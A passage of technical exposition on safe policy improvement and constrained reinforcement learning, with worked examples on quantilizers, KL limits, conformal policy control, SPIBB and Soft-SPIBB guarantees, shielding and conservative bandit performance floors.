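Raising c from 5 to 10 would add only 0.05 more to the mean reward but double the harm limit to 1%. The harm rate reaches its limit only if every harmful action remains. If harm is unrelated to reward, the harm rate stays at 0.1%. But when the reward is a flawed measure of what the owner wants, harmful actions may score well because of the flaw, and the limit is then the only protection.

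The policy in the example is a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to choosing the action with the highest estimated value. For c = 5, a program can approximate one by drawing 100 actions from the base, ranking them and picking one of the top 20 at random. A more common method is to draw n actions and take the best. This makes no action more than n times as likely as under the base, so the harm limit is the same as for a quantilizer with c = n, but the mean reward in the example is n/(n + 1), which for five draws is 0.83 instead of the quantilizer's 0.9.

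The cap weakens quickly if it applies to each step of a long task separately. With c = 2 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base. The probability of a harm that requires such a sequence could rise from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Capping the ratio for the whole sequence at 2 avoids this, but if the ten steps share the increase equally, each action's probability can rise by only about 7%.

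### Why an average limit protects less

Many training methods instead penalize the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which is the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the new policy:

KL = Σ π(a|x)·log( π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) )

KL is zero when the two policies are equal. Capping the ratio of their probabilities at c keeps KL at or below log c, as Prinster and colleagues also note in more general terms. But a small KL does not keep every ratio small, because KL is an average and can stay small while a few ratios become very large.

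The quantilizer with c = 5 has a KL of log 5, or about 1.61. If engineers limited KL to 1.61 without capping individual ratios, a new policy could raise the probability of the harmful actions from 0.1% to about 32% and reduce the probabilities of all the others by about a third. This stays within the limit because KL averages the logarithms of the ratios. The harmful actions become over 300 times as likely, but the logarithm of 300 is only about 5.7, and the logarithms for the other actions are slightly negative. With each ratio capped at 5, the probability of the harmful actions could not exceed 0.5%, whereas even a KL limit of 0.1 would allow it to reach 3.7%.

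A KL penalty is even weaker than a fixed limit on KL, because the policy will still move away from the base if the reward for a harmful action is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Conformal policy control

Someone still has to choose the cap. Prinster and colleagues' method derives one from the base's recorded data and α, the rate of constraint violations the user will tolerate.

The limit is a threshold β (beta), which works differently from the cap c. For each action, the method takes the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the base's probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

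π_β(a|x) ∝ min( π(a|x), β·π₀(a|x) )

Suppose the base policy chooses each of two actions half the time, while the new policy chooses the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%.

| β | Values after clipping | Probabilities after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 50% and 50% (the base) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.10 | 71% and 29% |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.10 | 83% and 17% |
| 1.8 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 90% and 10% (the new policy) |

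At β = 1, the combined policy makes the first action 1.67 times as likely as the base does, because rescaling raises the clipped values again. To recover the base, β must be no larger than the smallest ratio between the two policies, which is 0.2 here.

**Calibration on the base's data.** The method uses records of the base's actions and whether each one violated the constraint. To estimate the violation rate at a given β, it weights each record by how likely the combined policy would have been to take that action, relative to the base. It also adds one imaginary record for the next, unseen action, gives it the largest weight that action could have, and counts it as the worst possible violation.

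For example, suppose 5 of 99 recorded actions were violations and the tolerance is 10%. At a cautious β, each violation might have a weight of 1.5 and each other action 0.97. The imaginary record also has a weight of 1.5, so the estimate is 9 out of a total weight of about 100, or 9%, which passes. At a larger β, the weights might be 2 and 0.95. The estimate is then 12 out of about 101, or 11.8%, which fails.

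The search begins at the smallest β and stops before the first one that fails. If the estimates were 6%, 9%, 12% and 8%, and only the third failed, it would choose the second β even though the fourth also passes. Prinster and colleagues warn that picking the most aggressive candidate that looks safe favours candidates whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Their rule can give up some gain, since the fourth candidate may have been safe.

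A language model can produce far too many outputs for a program to rescale all their probabilities. The wrapper can instead use rejection sampling. It draws an output from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β·π₀/π), and repeats until it accepts one. In the two-action example at β = 1, it accepts the first action with probability 5/9 and always accepts the second, which gives the required 83% and 17%. It rejects 40% of the draws, so the system needs more computing time. When β is small, drawing from the base and accepting with probability min(1, π/(β·π₀)) is more efficient.

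**The guarantee.** For losses between 0 and B, the expected loss of the next action satisfies

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε

Here ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms and on average, when one record replaces another. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.24, so the limit is slightly looser than the one the user requested. The theorem holds for a finite number of records and makes no assumption about how engineers trained the new policy, but it has several conditions:

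- The base's true expected loss is at most α.
- Each policy gives some probability to every action that the others can take.
- At least one β passes the check.
- The weights are exact.

Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition fails in practice. Computing the exact weights takes too long once the records come from several rounds of changing policies, so their method approximates the earlier policies with a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples. The limit also requires the distribution of situations the system faces to stay the same, and it holds only on average over those situations.

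The guarantee is relative to α, not to the base's own violation rate. If the base violates the constraint 1% of the time and the user sets α to 10%, the violation rate can rise tenfold. A user who wants no increase might set α to the base's rate, but that usually leaves the module no room to depart from the base. In the example with 5 violations in 99 records, the estimate for the base is 6 out of 100 once the imaginary record is included. With α set to 5%, the method would fail at the first β and return the base.

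### Experiments with controlled policies

The first of the paper's three main experiments tests a related method by Prinster and colleagues that adjusts a filter instead of a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, and a second model had split the answers into claims. The filter removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among those it kept. Raising the confidence threshold can increase this share. If an answer has two true claims scored 0.6 and 0.7 and a false one scored 0.9, a stricter filter removes the true claims first, and the false share rises from a third to a half, then to 100%. On average over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the two alternatives.

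The second experiment does use conformal policy control. A program learning to predict robot arm movements, airfoil noise or healthcare use repeatedly chose which records to learn from. Prinster and colleagues added an artificial constraint that marked unusual records as off limits, though these tend to be the most informative for such a program. With α = 0.2, the method kept violations at the target on all three datasets while prediction errors fell. In some cases, the errors were lower than with no control.

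The third experiment imitates the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 32, to improve a score. Some sequences were infeasible, just as some proteins can't be produced in a laboratory. The base had learned from earlier improvements to a feasible sequence, and further rounds of training made the model more aggressive. The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80% without control. Adding control let the user limit that share through α, and the scores still improved.

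With α above 0.6, the controlled model did slightly better than the uncontrolled one. Prinster and colleagues suggest that it wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. They found a similar effect on a two-dimensional optimization problem. With α = 0.4, violations stayed below the target, and the reward was about the same as without control or slightly higher.

Limiting departures from the base can therefore improve performance when violations also waste the module's effort. Prinster and colleagues report this improvement at α above 0.6, which they call "moderate" control, but a limit above 60% is loose by most standards. An infeasible sequence in their simulation wastes one evaluation. If each violation could injure a patient, the owner would need a far stricter limit, and their result does not show that performance would hold up under that limit.

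## Certifying an improvement from recorded data

Prinster and colleagues use the base policy's records to limit how often a new policy violates a constraint. Safe policy improvement uses such records to give a guarantee about return, with the same failure probability δ and permitted loss ζ as before. The method works from a fixed set of records, each with a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, and can't run a new policy to test it. If the records don't support any change, it keeps the base policy.

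Certifying an improvement from recorded data suits owners for whom trial and error is too risky. Laroche and colleagues mention crop management and clinical tests, where a treatment's effect may take years to appear, so a bad update could stay in use for a long time.

### Testing a candidate on held-out records

*High-confidence policy improvement* is the most direct method. Laroche and colleagues trace it to work by Paduraru (2013), Mandel and colleagues (2014) and Thomas and colleagues (2015). Engineers split the recorded data in two, train a candidate policy on one part, and use the other to calculate a lower confidence limit on the candidate's return. They accept the candidate only if this limit is at least as high as the base policy's return.

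For example, suppose the base chooses between treatments A and B at random and succeeds in 70% of cases, and the candidate always chooses B. If B succeeded in 74% of the 1,000 held-out cases that received it, the 95% lower limit is about 71.7% and the candidate passes. With the same success rate in only 250 cases, the limit is about 69.4%, so the method returns the base, although the candidate is probably better.

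In longer tasks, few recorded runs resemble what the candidate would do. The usual remedy is *importance sampling*, which weights each run by how much more likely the candidate is than the base to take the actions in that run. If the base picks one of two actions at random at each of ten steps, and the candidate always picks the first, only about one run in 1,024 matches the candidate. That run gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get zero. About ten of 10,000 recorded runs would therefore be useful, and with twenty steps it would take about a million runs to find one. Laroche and colleagues cite a result by Guo and colleagues (2017) that the amount of data these methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task. But the methods need no model of the environment and work even when the number of states is infinite.

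### Comparing with the base in every plausible environment

Petrik and colleagues (2016) use the records to build a model of the environment instead. The records show only roughly how often each action leads to each next state, so many environments remain plausible. *Robust baseline regret* looks for the policy with the best improvement in the least favourable of them:

max over policies π of min over plausible environments M of { return of π in M − return of base in M }

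The safety guarantee holds because the search includes the base policy. The base's improvement over itself is zero in every environment, so the maximum worst-case improvement can't be negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set of plausible environments includes the true one, in which case the chosen policy is no worse than the base.

Comparing each policy with the base, as the formula does, can change which policy is chosen. Suppose the base would earn 10 in one plausible environment and 4 in another. A cautious policy would earn 5 in both, and a bolder one would earn 11 and 4.5. A method that maximizes the worst-case return picks the cautious policy, because 5 is more than 4.5, but this would cut the return from 10 to 5 if the first environment is the real one. Robust baseline regret picks the bolder policy, which beats the base in both environments.

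Laroche and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a simulated task where a program had to cross a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The method that maximized worst-case return learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where there was the most recorded data, instead of heading for the goal.

Petrik and colleagues proved that the exact search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Their approximate version has no formal proof. It assumes that the records give the exact effects of the base policy's own actions, which is a lot to assume if the base policy tries every action now and then. It also relies on a separate safety test to keep its guarantee, and this test always failed in the experiments by Laroche and colleagues.

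### Copying the base where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues found a version that is easy to compute, called *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB). If the records contain fewer than N observations of an action in a given state, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the base. The method gives the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. It then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

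The table shows one such step for a state with 1,000 recorded visits and N = 100. The second-to-last column shows what a method without protection would do.

| Action | Base's probability | Observations | Estimated value | No protection | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 600 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 38% | 380 | 0.6 | 0% | 98% |
| C | 2% | 20 | 0.9 | 100% | 2% |

Suppose the estimates for A and B are right, but C's 20 trials happened to go well and its true value is 0.2. The base policy then averages 0.532 in this state, SPIBB 0.592, and the unprotected method only 0.2. If C's true value is 0.9, the unprotected method averages 0.9 and SPIBB 0.606, so the copying rule gives up most of the possible gain.

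SPIBB also keeps taking C 2% of the time even when C's estimated value is very low. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely observed action but not raise it. If C's estimated value were 0.1, the variant would drop C and always choose B. This variant was safer in most of their experiments and usually earned more, but the safety proof doesn't cover it.

The grid experiment had 100,000 runs, each with different records. The base policy had a return of 0.4, and the best possible return was 0.6. The measure of safety was the average return of the worst 1% of runs. With N = 20, both versions of SPIBB were safe by this measure and came close to the best possible return when the dataset was large. The unprotected method improved on the base on average but sometimes learned disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because the base took some actions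 so rarely that the records contained only one or two examples of them.

How much the protection helps depends on the base policy. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, a poor base was easy to beat, and the unprotected method was safe and better on average, while SPIBB was too conservative when data were scarce. With a base close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods passed the test on the worst 1% of runs. An owner with a good base therefore has more reason to accept SPIBB's smaller gains.

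### The SPIBB theorem

Let |X| be the number of states, |A| the number of actions and V_max an upper limit on the size of the return. With probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's new policy has a return no more than ζ below the base's, where

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · log(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ) ) − (estimated return of new policy − estimated return of base)

The proof has three main steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated effects of every well-observed action are within ε of the true ones, where ε is the square root in the formula. Rarely observed actions need no estimates of their own. The new policy takes them exactly as often as the base did, so the proof treats them as part of what happens after a well-observed action, and the base's records already contain fair samples of that.
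2. Errors of this size change a policy's estimated return by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). The comparison involves two policies, so the total error is at most twice that.
3. The base satisfies the copying rule, so it is one of the policies in the search. The chosen policy's estimated return therefore can't be lower than the base's.

The estimated improvement lowers ζ, which strengthens the owner's guarantee. If the first term is 0.1 and the new policy's estimated improvement over the base is 0.15, then ζ is −0.05, which certifies a gain of at least 0.05. The theorem covers every policy that follows the copying rule, so searching among them doesn't require extra data.

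### How many observations a certificate takes

The grid task has 25 states and four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. Suppose its owner wants δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of 0.1. Setting the estimated improvement aside, the formula gives

N = 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ) = 1,280,000 × 25.6 ≈ 33 million

observations for each state-action pair where the new policy may depart from the base. If the base visits a state once in 25 steps and takes a certain action there 1% of the time, it would take about 82 billion recorded steps to reach that number. An older condition, based on a theorem by Petrik and colleagues, asks for a quarter as many observations but needs them for every pair.

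The long horizon multiplies this figure by 400, since 1/(1 − γ)² = 400, and the permitted loss multiplies it by another 100. Even so, the guarantee is loose, because the certified policy could still fall from 0.4 to 0.3 in a task where the best possible improvement is only 0.2.

For N = 20, which worked well in the experiments, the theorem allows a loss of about 128 in a task where no return exceeds 1. The theorem therefore adds no guarantee at that setting, and the good results are only experimental evidence for the copying rule.

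A controlled trial needs far fewer cases because it compares only two policies and measures their outcomes directly. Suppose half of the cases go to the base and half to the system with the module. The standard formula for the number of cases in each half, or *arm*, is

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a one-sided error of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% *power*), z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. If the base succeeds in 70% of cases and the module raises this to 80%, as in the running example, the trial needs about 230 cases per arm. If the module raises it only to 71%, the trial needs about 25,700.

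Small gains can therefore require too many cases to certify. An organization with 1,000 cases a year would need more than 50 years to complete the larger trial. Allowing a small loss doesn't solve this for a module that is only as good as the base, because showing that it loses at most one success per hundred cases would take about 26,000 cases per arm. These sample sizes are for average effects; a later section covers rare harms.

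The trial also requires using the module on real cases before anyone knows whether it is safe. Evaluating the module on recorded data avoids this. The floors in the next section limit the loss during live use.

### Soft-SPIBB and the gap in its proof

SPIBB treats 99 observations very differently from 100. Nadjahi and colleagues proposed a softer version, Soft-SPIBB, which gives each state a budget for departures from the base:

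Σ e(s, a)·|π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here π_b is the base policy, and e(s, a) measures the uncertainty about action a, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. In the three-action example, B has 19 times as many observations as C, so a change to C's probability uses 4.4 times as much of the budget as the same change to B's. The new policy can still try C a little more often than the base policy did.

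Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that this method isn't provably safe, although Nadjahi and colleagues had claimed it was. The safety proof assumes that the uncertainty at the next step is, on average, less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty, or about 1.05 times for γ = 0.95.

This assumption fails even for a state with one action that leads to either of two final states with equal probability. Each final state gets about half of the observations, so its uncertainty is about √2 (1.41) times that of the first state. The increase is larger with more possible next states. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no base policy and dataset for which the assumption held everywhere.

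The repair adds a second constraint. In every state, the new policy's actions must have an average estimated value at least as high as the base's:

Σ Q̂(s, a)·π(a|s) ≥ Σ Q̂(s, a)·π_b(a|s)

Q̂(s, a) is the base policy's average recorded return after taking action a in state s. With this estimate, the new policy loses at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max bounds the size of the return in a single run.

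The proof uses the performance difference lemma again. At each step, the new constraint keeps the estimated advantage over the base from being negative, and the budget limits the effect of estimation errors to εG_max. Summing these errors over the discounted task gives the bound. The proof needs independent returns for each state-action pair, which are hard to get from one long run because returns from neighbouring steps share most of their rewards.

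Scholl and colleagues then measured how much data the certified methods need on a simulated river with 25 states and five actions, where a person in a boat tries to stay as close as possible to a waterfall without going over it. The base policy scores 29.5 and the best policy scores 43.1. They set ε = 0.01, which limits the loss to 8, so the certified minimum is 21.5. The table gives the average score of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

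| Recorded steps | Repaired Soft-SPIBB | Same, with a tighter error estimate | DUIPI | DUIPI's own lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The tighter error estimate accounts for how much the recorded returns vary. DUIPI, an older method, lowers each action's estimated value according to how uncertain that estimate is. It gives much better results once there are 500,000 steps, but its lower bound isn't a strict guarantee because it relies on approximations, including treating the values as normally distributed.

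With a million records for only 25 states, the repaired method gained 2.6 out of a possible 13.6, or 5.9 with the tighter estimate. When Scholl and colleagues made the guarantee stricter by halving the permitted loss to 4, the scores after a million steps fell from 32.1 to 30.9 and from 35.4 to 33.2. The certified limits held in every run, which suggests that they are looser than necessary.

They left the original SPIBB out of this comparison because it would need about 2.1 million observations per pair to limit the loss to 8. (The paper's figure of 1.83 million corresponds to δ = 0.95 instead of the stated 0.05.) In a separate experiment on the same river, they chose settings for performance alone and used a threshold of 7.

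In that experiment, methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions had better average scores, while methods that restrict departures from the base did better in the worst 1% of runs. Lowering values also requires careful tuning. On the grid task, Laroche and colleagues tested a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely observed actions. It worked very well with a penalty setting of 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like the unprotected method, and at 0.004 the program stayed in the middle of the grid.

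### Tighter analysis and known structure

Part of SPIBB's data requirement comes from the term 2^|X|, which allows for an action leading to any of the states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed this term by breaking each outcome into a series of yes-or-no questions. With four possible next states, the first question is whether the outcome is the first state, the next is whether it is the second if not the first, and so on. These questions are used only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same but can use a smaller N for the same guarantee.

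The table applies their formulas to the earlier settings, with δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of 0.1. The last row also replaces the general error bound with an interval for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Analysis | Observations per pair, 25 states | Observations per pair, 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 32.8 million | 101 million |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 18.3 million | 21.8 million |
| Yes-or-no outcomes, tighter interval | 13.3 million | 16.7 million |

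The reduction grows with the number of states, because the original requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the new ones grow only with its logarithm. Wienhöft and colleagues mention a tenfold reduction at around 100 states, but their formula for yes-or-no outcomes gives just under fivefold. They acknowledge that the new requirements are still infeasible in practice.

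Their experiments therefore also used small thresholds. They chose a threshold for the original SPIBB, calculated the loss it permits, and found the smaller threshold that permits the same loss under the new analysis. On the grid task, the new policy began to improve on the base with about half as much data.

Knowledge about the environment can reduce the data needed much further. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) consider tasks where the same unknown probability applies in many places. For example, a robot on a slippery floor may have the same chance of slipping on every square. If the records contain 10 observations for each of 20 squares, the method can pool them and treat each square as if it had 200.

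Engelen and colleagues also remove, without needing any data, any action whose best possible result is worse than what the policy can guarantee by acting differently. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid task and in rock-paper-scissors. Removing actions saved about as much data in two other tasks, including a simulated taxi, but made no difference in the remaining three.

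They measured these savings with thresholds of 200 or 1,000 observations, which are far too low for a useful certificate. In the 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the permitted loss was about 41 points at a threshold of 200 and 19 points at 1,000. If a player can win or lose one point per round, two policies can differ by at most 40 points, so a threshold of 200 guarantees nothing.

Pooling also made the worst runs worse, because a wrong pooled estimate affects every square that shares it instead of just one. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced this problem in the game and kept most of the saving.

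### Shields and world models

A guarantee about return doesn't prevent a policy from entering dangerous states, and SPIBB copies the base policy's risks. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) add a shield calculated from the same records. For each possible transition, they estimate a range that probably contains its true probability. Assuming the worst values in these ranges, they calculate each action's chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, and block actions whose chance is too low. SPIBB then chooses among the remaining actions.

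An action can be harmless and still fail this check because the records contain too few examples of it. If an action led to a crash once in 100 trials, its estimated risk is 1%. With an error probability of 0.01% per transition, the method for setting the ranges puts the upper limit on that risk at about 23%. With 100 crashes in 10,000 trials, the estimate is still 1%, but the upper limit is about 3%.

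Galesloot and colleagues report that in most cases on four benchmarks, the shield kept SPIBB from producing unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. The shield is one of the few protections that can increase gains as well as reduce harm, probably because unsafe states also earn low rewards. But the owner has to know in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

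The limit on risk also applies separately in each state and ignores risks already taken. Suppose the shield requires a 95% chance of success from each state onward. A policy could then take ten actions in a row that each had a 5% chance of a crash, as long as a safe route remained after each one. Its total crash risk would be about 40%.

For tasks with too many states to count, *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) combines policy improvement with a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict rewards and next states. Like a critic, a world model can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. In one example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true rewards are all negative, so planning with the model leads the agent into that region.

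The network may also fail to distinguish two situations in which the same action has very different results. For example, an action might earn 2 in 99% of cases and lose 200 in the remaining 1%, for an average of −0.02. If the current policy seldom takes that action, the records may contain only the good outcomes.

Delgrange and colleagues keep the likelihood ratio between 2 − C and C at each update, for some C between 1 and 2. For finite problems with exact values, they prove that these updates never reduce the return and eventually reach the best policy. Their practical algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

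However, DeepSPI learns by acting in the environment, so it can't certify a policy before use. It also compares each policy with the previous one instead of the original base. With C = 1.2, an action could become 6.2 times as likely after ten updates, and any errors in the individual comparisons could add up.

### Abstaining where good rules disagree

SPIBB decides whether to copy the base by counting observations, however large the difference between the actions appears to be. *Policy learning with abstention* instead bases this decision on whether the data show which action is better. It applies mainly to single decisions, such as the choice of a treatment. The method first finds all the rules that could plausibly be the best, given the records. If they all choose the same action for a case, the system takes it. If they disagree, the system abstains and the wrapper uses the base's action.

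Suppose the base policy gives everyone treatment A, and the records show how much higher the success rate is with treatment B. The margins of error below hold for all three groups at once with probability 1 − δ.

| Age group | B's advantage, in percentage points | Plausible best rules | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 12 ± 4 | all choose B | B |
| 40 to 60 | 1 ± 4 | disagree | A (the base) |
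| Over 60 | −10 ± 4 | all choose A | A |

If the groups are equally large, the success rate rises by about 4 points overall, and by at least 2.7. Abstaining for the middle group gives up about a third of a point if the estimated gain of 1 point is right, and avoids a loss of up to a point if B is worse there.

When the margins hold, the truly best rule is among the plausible ones. Wherever all the plausible rules agree, they therefore choose the best action, which is at least as good as the base's. The base acts everywhere else, so the average result can't fall below the base's by any amount.

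The argument requires the search to include one rule that is best for every group. If the search allows only rules with a single age limit, but the best rule is more complicated, the best of the allowed rules may make some groups worse off. The method could then adopt that rule for groups it harms and abstain for groups it would have helped.

### What the records must be like

All these certificates assume that the environment hasn't changed since the base policy produced the records. If a hospital's patients become older, or a robot's gripper wears out, adding more old records makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct them. Engineers can discard the older records, but then they have less data for the estimates.

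Most of the methods also require the probability that the base would choose each action. SPIBB copies these probabilities, and high-confidence improvement uses them as weights. They are available when the base is a program, but when it is a group of doctors, someone has to estimate them. Wienhöft and colleagues cite a version of SPIBB by Simão and colleagues (2020) that uses estimated probabilities. It is harder to correct for information that the doctors used but didn't record. If they chose surgery for patients who looked strong, the records will make surgery appear more effective than it is.

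The SPIBB proof requires records from the base policy. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on the grid task with records from a policy that chose actions at random. It still did better than the other methods, but it was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were 20 or fewer recorded runs.

Counting observations also requires a finite and fairly small number of states. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so every count is zero or one and SPIBB would return the base everywhere. Laroche and colleagues handle this with approximate counts, in which similar states count as partial observations of each other. They tested this on a simulated helicopter with 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. On average, a standard neural-network method did significantly worse than the base, while SPIBB with approximate counts did better than the base. With a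 threshold of at least 8, it also improved the average of the worst 10% of runs. The theorem doesn't cover approximate counts, so the evidence is again only experimental.

A 95% confidence level applies to one test of one candidate. If engineers test 20 candidates that are all slightly worse than the base, each on fresh records, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. Testing each candidate at a significance level of 0.25% instead of 5% keeps that chance below 5%. Each test then needs a little more than twice as many cases for the same power, or about 55,000 per arm to detect an increase from 70% to 71%.

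## Learning in deployment under a performance floor

Certifying a module from old records takes a lot of data, and the records may contain little evidence about cases where the module would act differently from the base policy. The alternative is to let the module act on live cases and learn from the results, while the wrapper limits how much the system can lose. A performance floor caps this loss at a fraction α of what the base policy would have earned so far.

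### Regret to the base and regret to the best option

Most of the theory uses a setting called the *multi-armed bandit*. In each of n rounds, a learner picks one of several options and receives a reward. One option is the base, which earns μ₀ per round on average. The others are modules, or versions of one module, with unknown average rewards. The choice in one round doesn't affect the rewards in later rounds.

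*Regret* is the amount by which the learner falls short of always choosing one fixed option. If μ* is the average reward of the best option, then

regret to the base = nμ₀ − expected total reward

regret to the best option = nμ* − expected total reward

Suppose the base policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 cases. The module's success rate is unknown and could be either 80% or 60%.

| Choice | Regret if the module succeeds in 80% | Regret if the module succeeds in 60% |
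|---|---|---|
| Always the base | 0 to the base, 100 to the best | 0 to the base, 0 to the best |
| Always the module | −100 to the base, 0 to the best | 100 to the base, 100 to the best |

Always choosing the base is safe but may give up 100 successes. The learner can only find out whether the module is better by trying it, and every trial may add to its regret relative to the base. A floor allows that regret to reach at most αμ₀t by round t, which is 70 successes after all 1,000 cases if α = 0.1.

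### Keeping a budget

Wu and colleagues track how far the system is above its floor. They call this amount the *budget*:

budget after t rounds = total reward − (1 − α)μ₀t

The simplest rule for deciding when the module may act comes from Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*. Their algorithm, GenCB, assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the base earns a known, constant reward μ₀. In each round, the module acts if the system would still meet the floor even if the module earned nothing in that round. Otherwise, the base acts.

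With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the floor rises by 0.45 per round. Each round with the base policy adds 0.05 to the budget, and the module may act only when the budget is at least 0.45.

| Round | Who acts | Reward | Total reward | Floor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | base | 0.5 each | 4.5 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | module | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| 11 | module | 0 | 5.5 | 4.95 | 0.55 |
| 12 | module | 0 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 0.10 |
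| 13–19 | base | 0.5 each | 9.0 | 8.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | module | 1 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.00 |

Nine rounds with the base build up enough budget for one failed trial. In general it takes (1 − α)/α rounds, where α is the fraction of the base's performance the owner is willing to lose, so an owner who tolerates a loss of only 1% needs 99 rounds for each failed trial. A good module soon adds enough to the budget to cover its own trials. If it averages 0.6, each trial adds an average of 0.15, three times as much as a round with the base.

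GenCB can keep using a bad module indefinitely. Du and colleagues assume that at least one of the new options is better than the base, and the learning method inside GenCB chooses only among the new options. If the only module averages 0.4, the algorithm as printed keeps trying it whenever the budget allows. The module then acts in about half of all rounds and the system averages 0.45, exactly at the floor, so the owner permanently loses the full 10% that the floor allows. Letting the learning method choose the base as well would avoid this.

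### What the floor costs

Wu and colleagues do include the base among the options. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on the standard *upper confidence bound* (UCB) method. UCB optimistically estimates each option's value as its average reward so far plus an error margin that shrinks with more trials. It picks the option with the highest estimate, so it keeps trying uncertain options until the evidence rules them out.

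Conservative UCB starts with the same pick but checks the budget by valuing the module's past rounds, and the proposed one, at the lower end of the module's confidence interval. If this lower estimate of the budget is negative, the base policy acts.

A more obvious approach is to let the base policy act until it has accumulated enough reward above the floor to cover anything the learner might lose later. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the base gains 0.05 over the floor per round, so covering a possible loss of 2,000 units takes 2,000/0.05 = 40,000 rounds, during which the learner learns nothing about the module. Wu and colleagues show that this approach can multiply the usual regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here.

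Conservative UCB only adds a term. With K modules and n rounds, its regret to the best option is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows with the logarithm of n. The square root is the ordinary cost of learning, which UCB would pay without a floor. The other term is the price of the floor, and it doubles when α is halved.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Any method that meets the floor will, for some set of average rewards, have regret of at least the order of √(Kn) or K/(αμ₀), whichever is larger. The first term is the ordinary regret from learning, and the second comes from the floor. With one module, a million rounds, μ₀ = 0.5 and a 10% floor, the terms are 1,000 and 20, ignoring constants. The floor term is the larger one only when α is below about 0.2%, or below about 2% in a trial of 10,000 rounds.

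The lower bound holds even if the system has to meet the floor only at the end, so in theory, enforcing the floor at every round adds no regret in the worst case. In practice it does add some, because the learner can't explore freely at the start. In simulations with a base at 0.5, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, Wu and colleagues found that a method that had to meet the floor only in the final round had very low regret but broke the floor early on. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as UCB.

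The additional reward GenCB loses by staying above the performance floor doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Once the learner mostly picks options better than the base policy, its margin above the floor grows faster than it would under the base policy, so it no longer needs to fall back on it.

The two algorithms also protect different quantities. Conservative UCB protects the expected reward of the options it chooses, with probability at least 1 − δ, so a run of bad luck can still push actual revenue below the floor. GenCB protects the reward actually received, with certainty. Du and colleagues have in mind borrowers such as a start-up that must earn enough to service its debt. But GenCB requires the base policy's reward to be constant or to stay within a known range above zero. If the base policy sometimes fails and earns nothing, its reward on individual cases doesn't meet this condition,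 though its daily revenue might.

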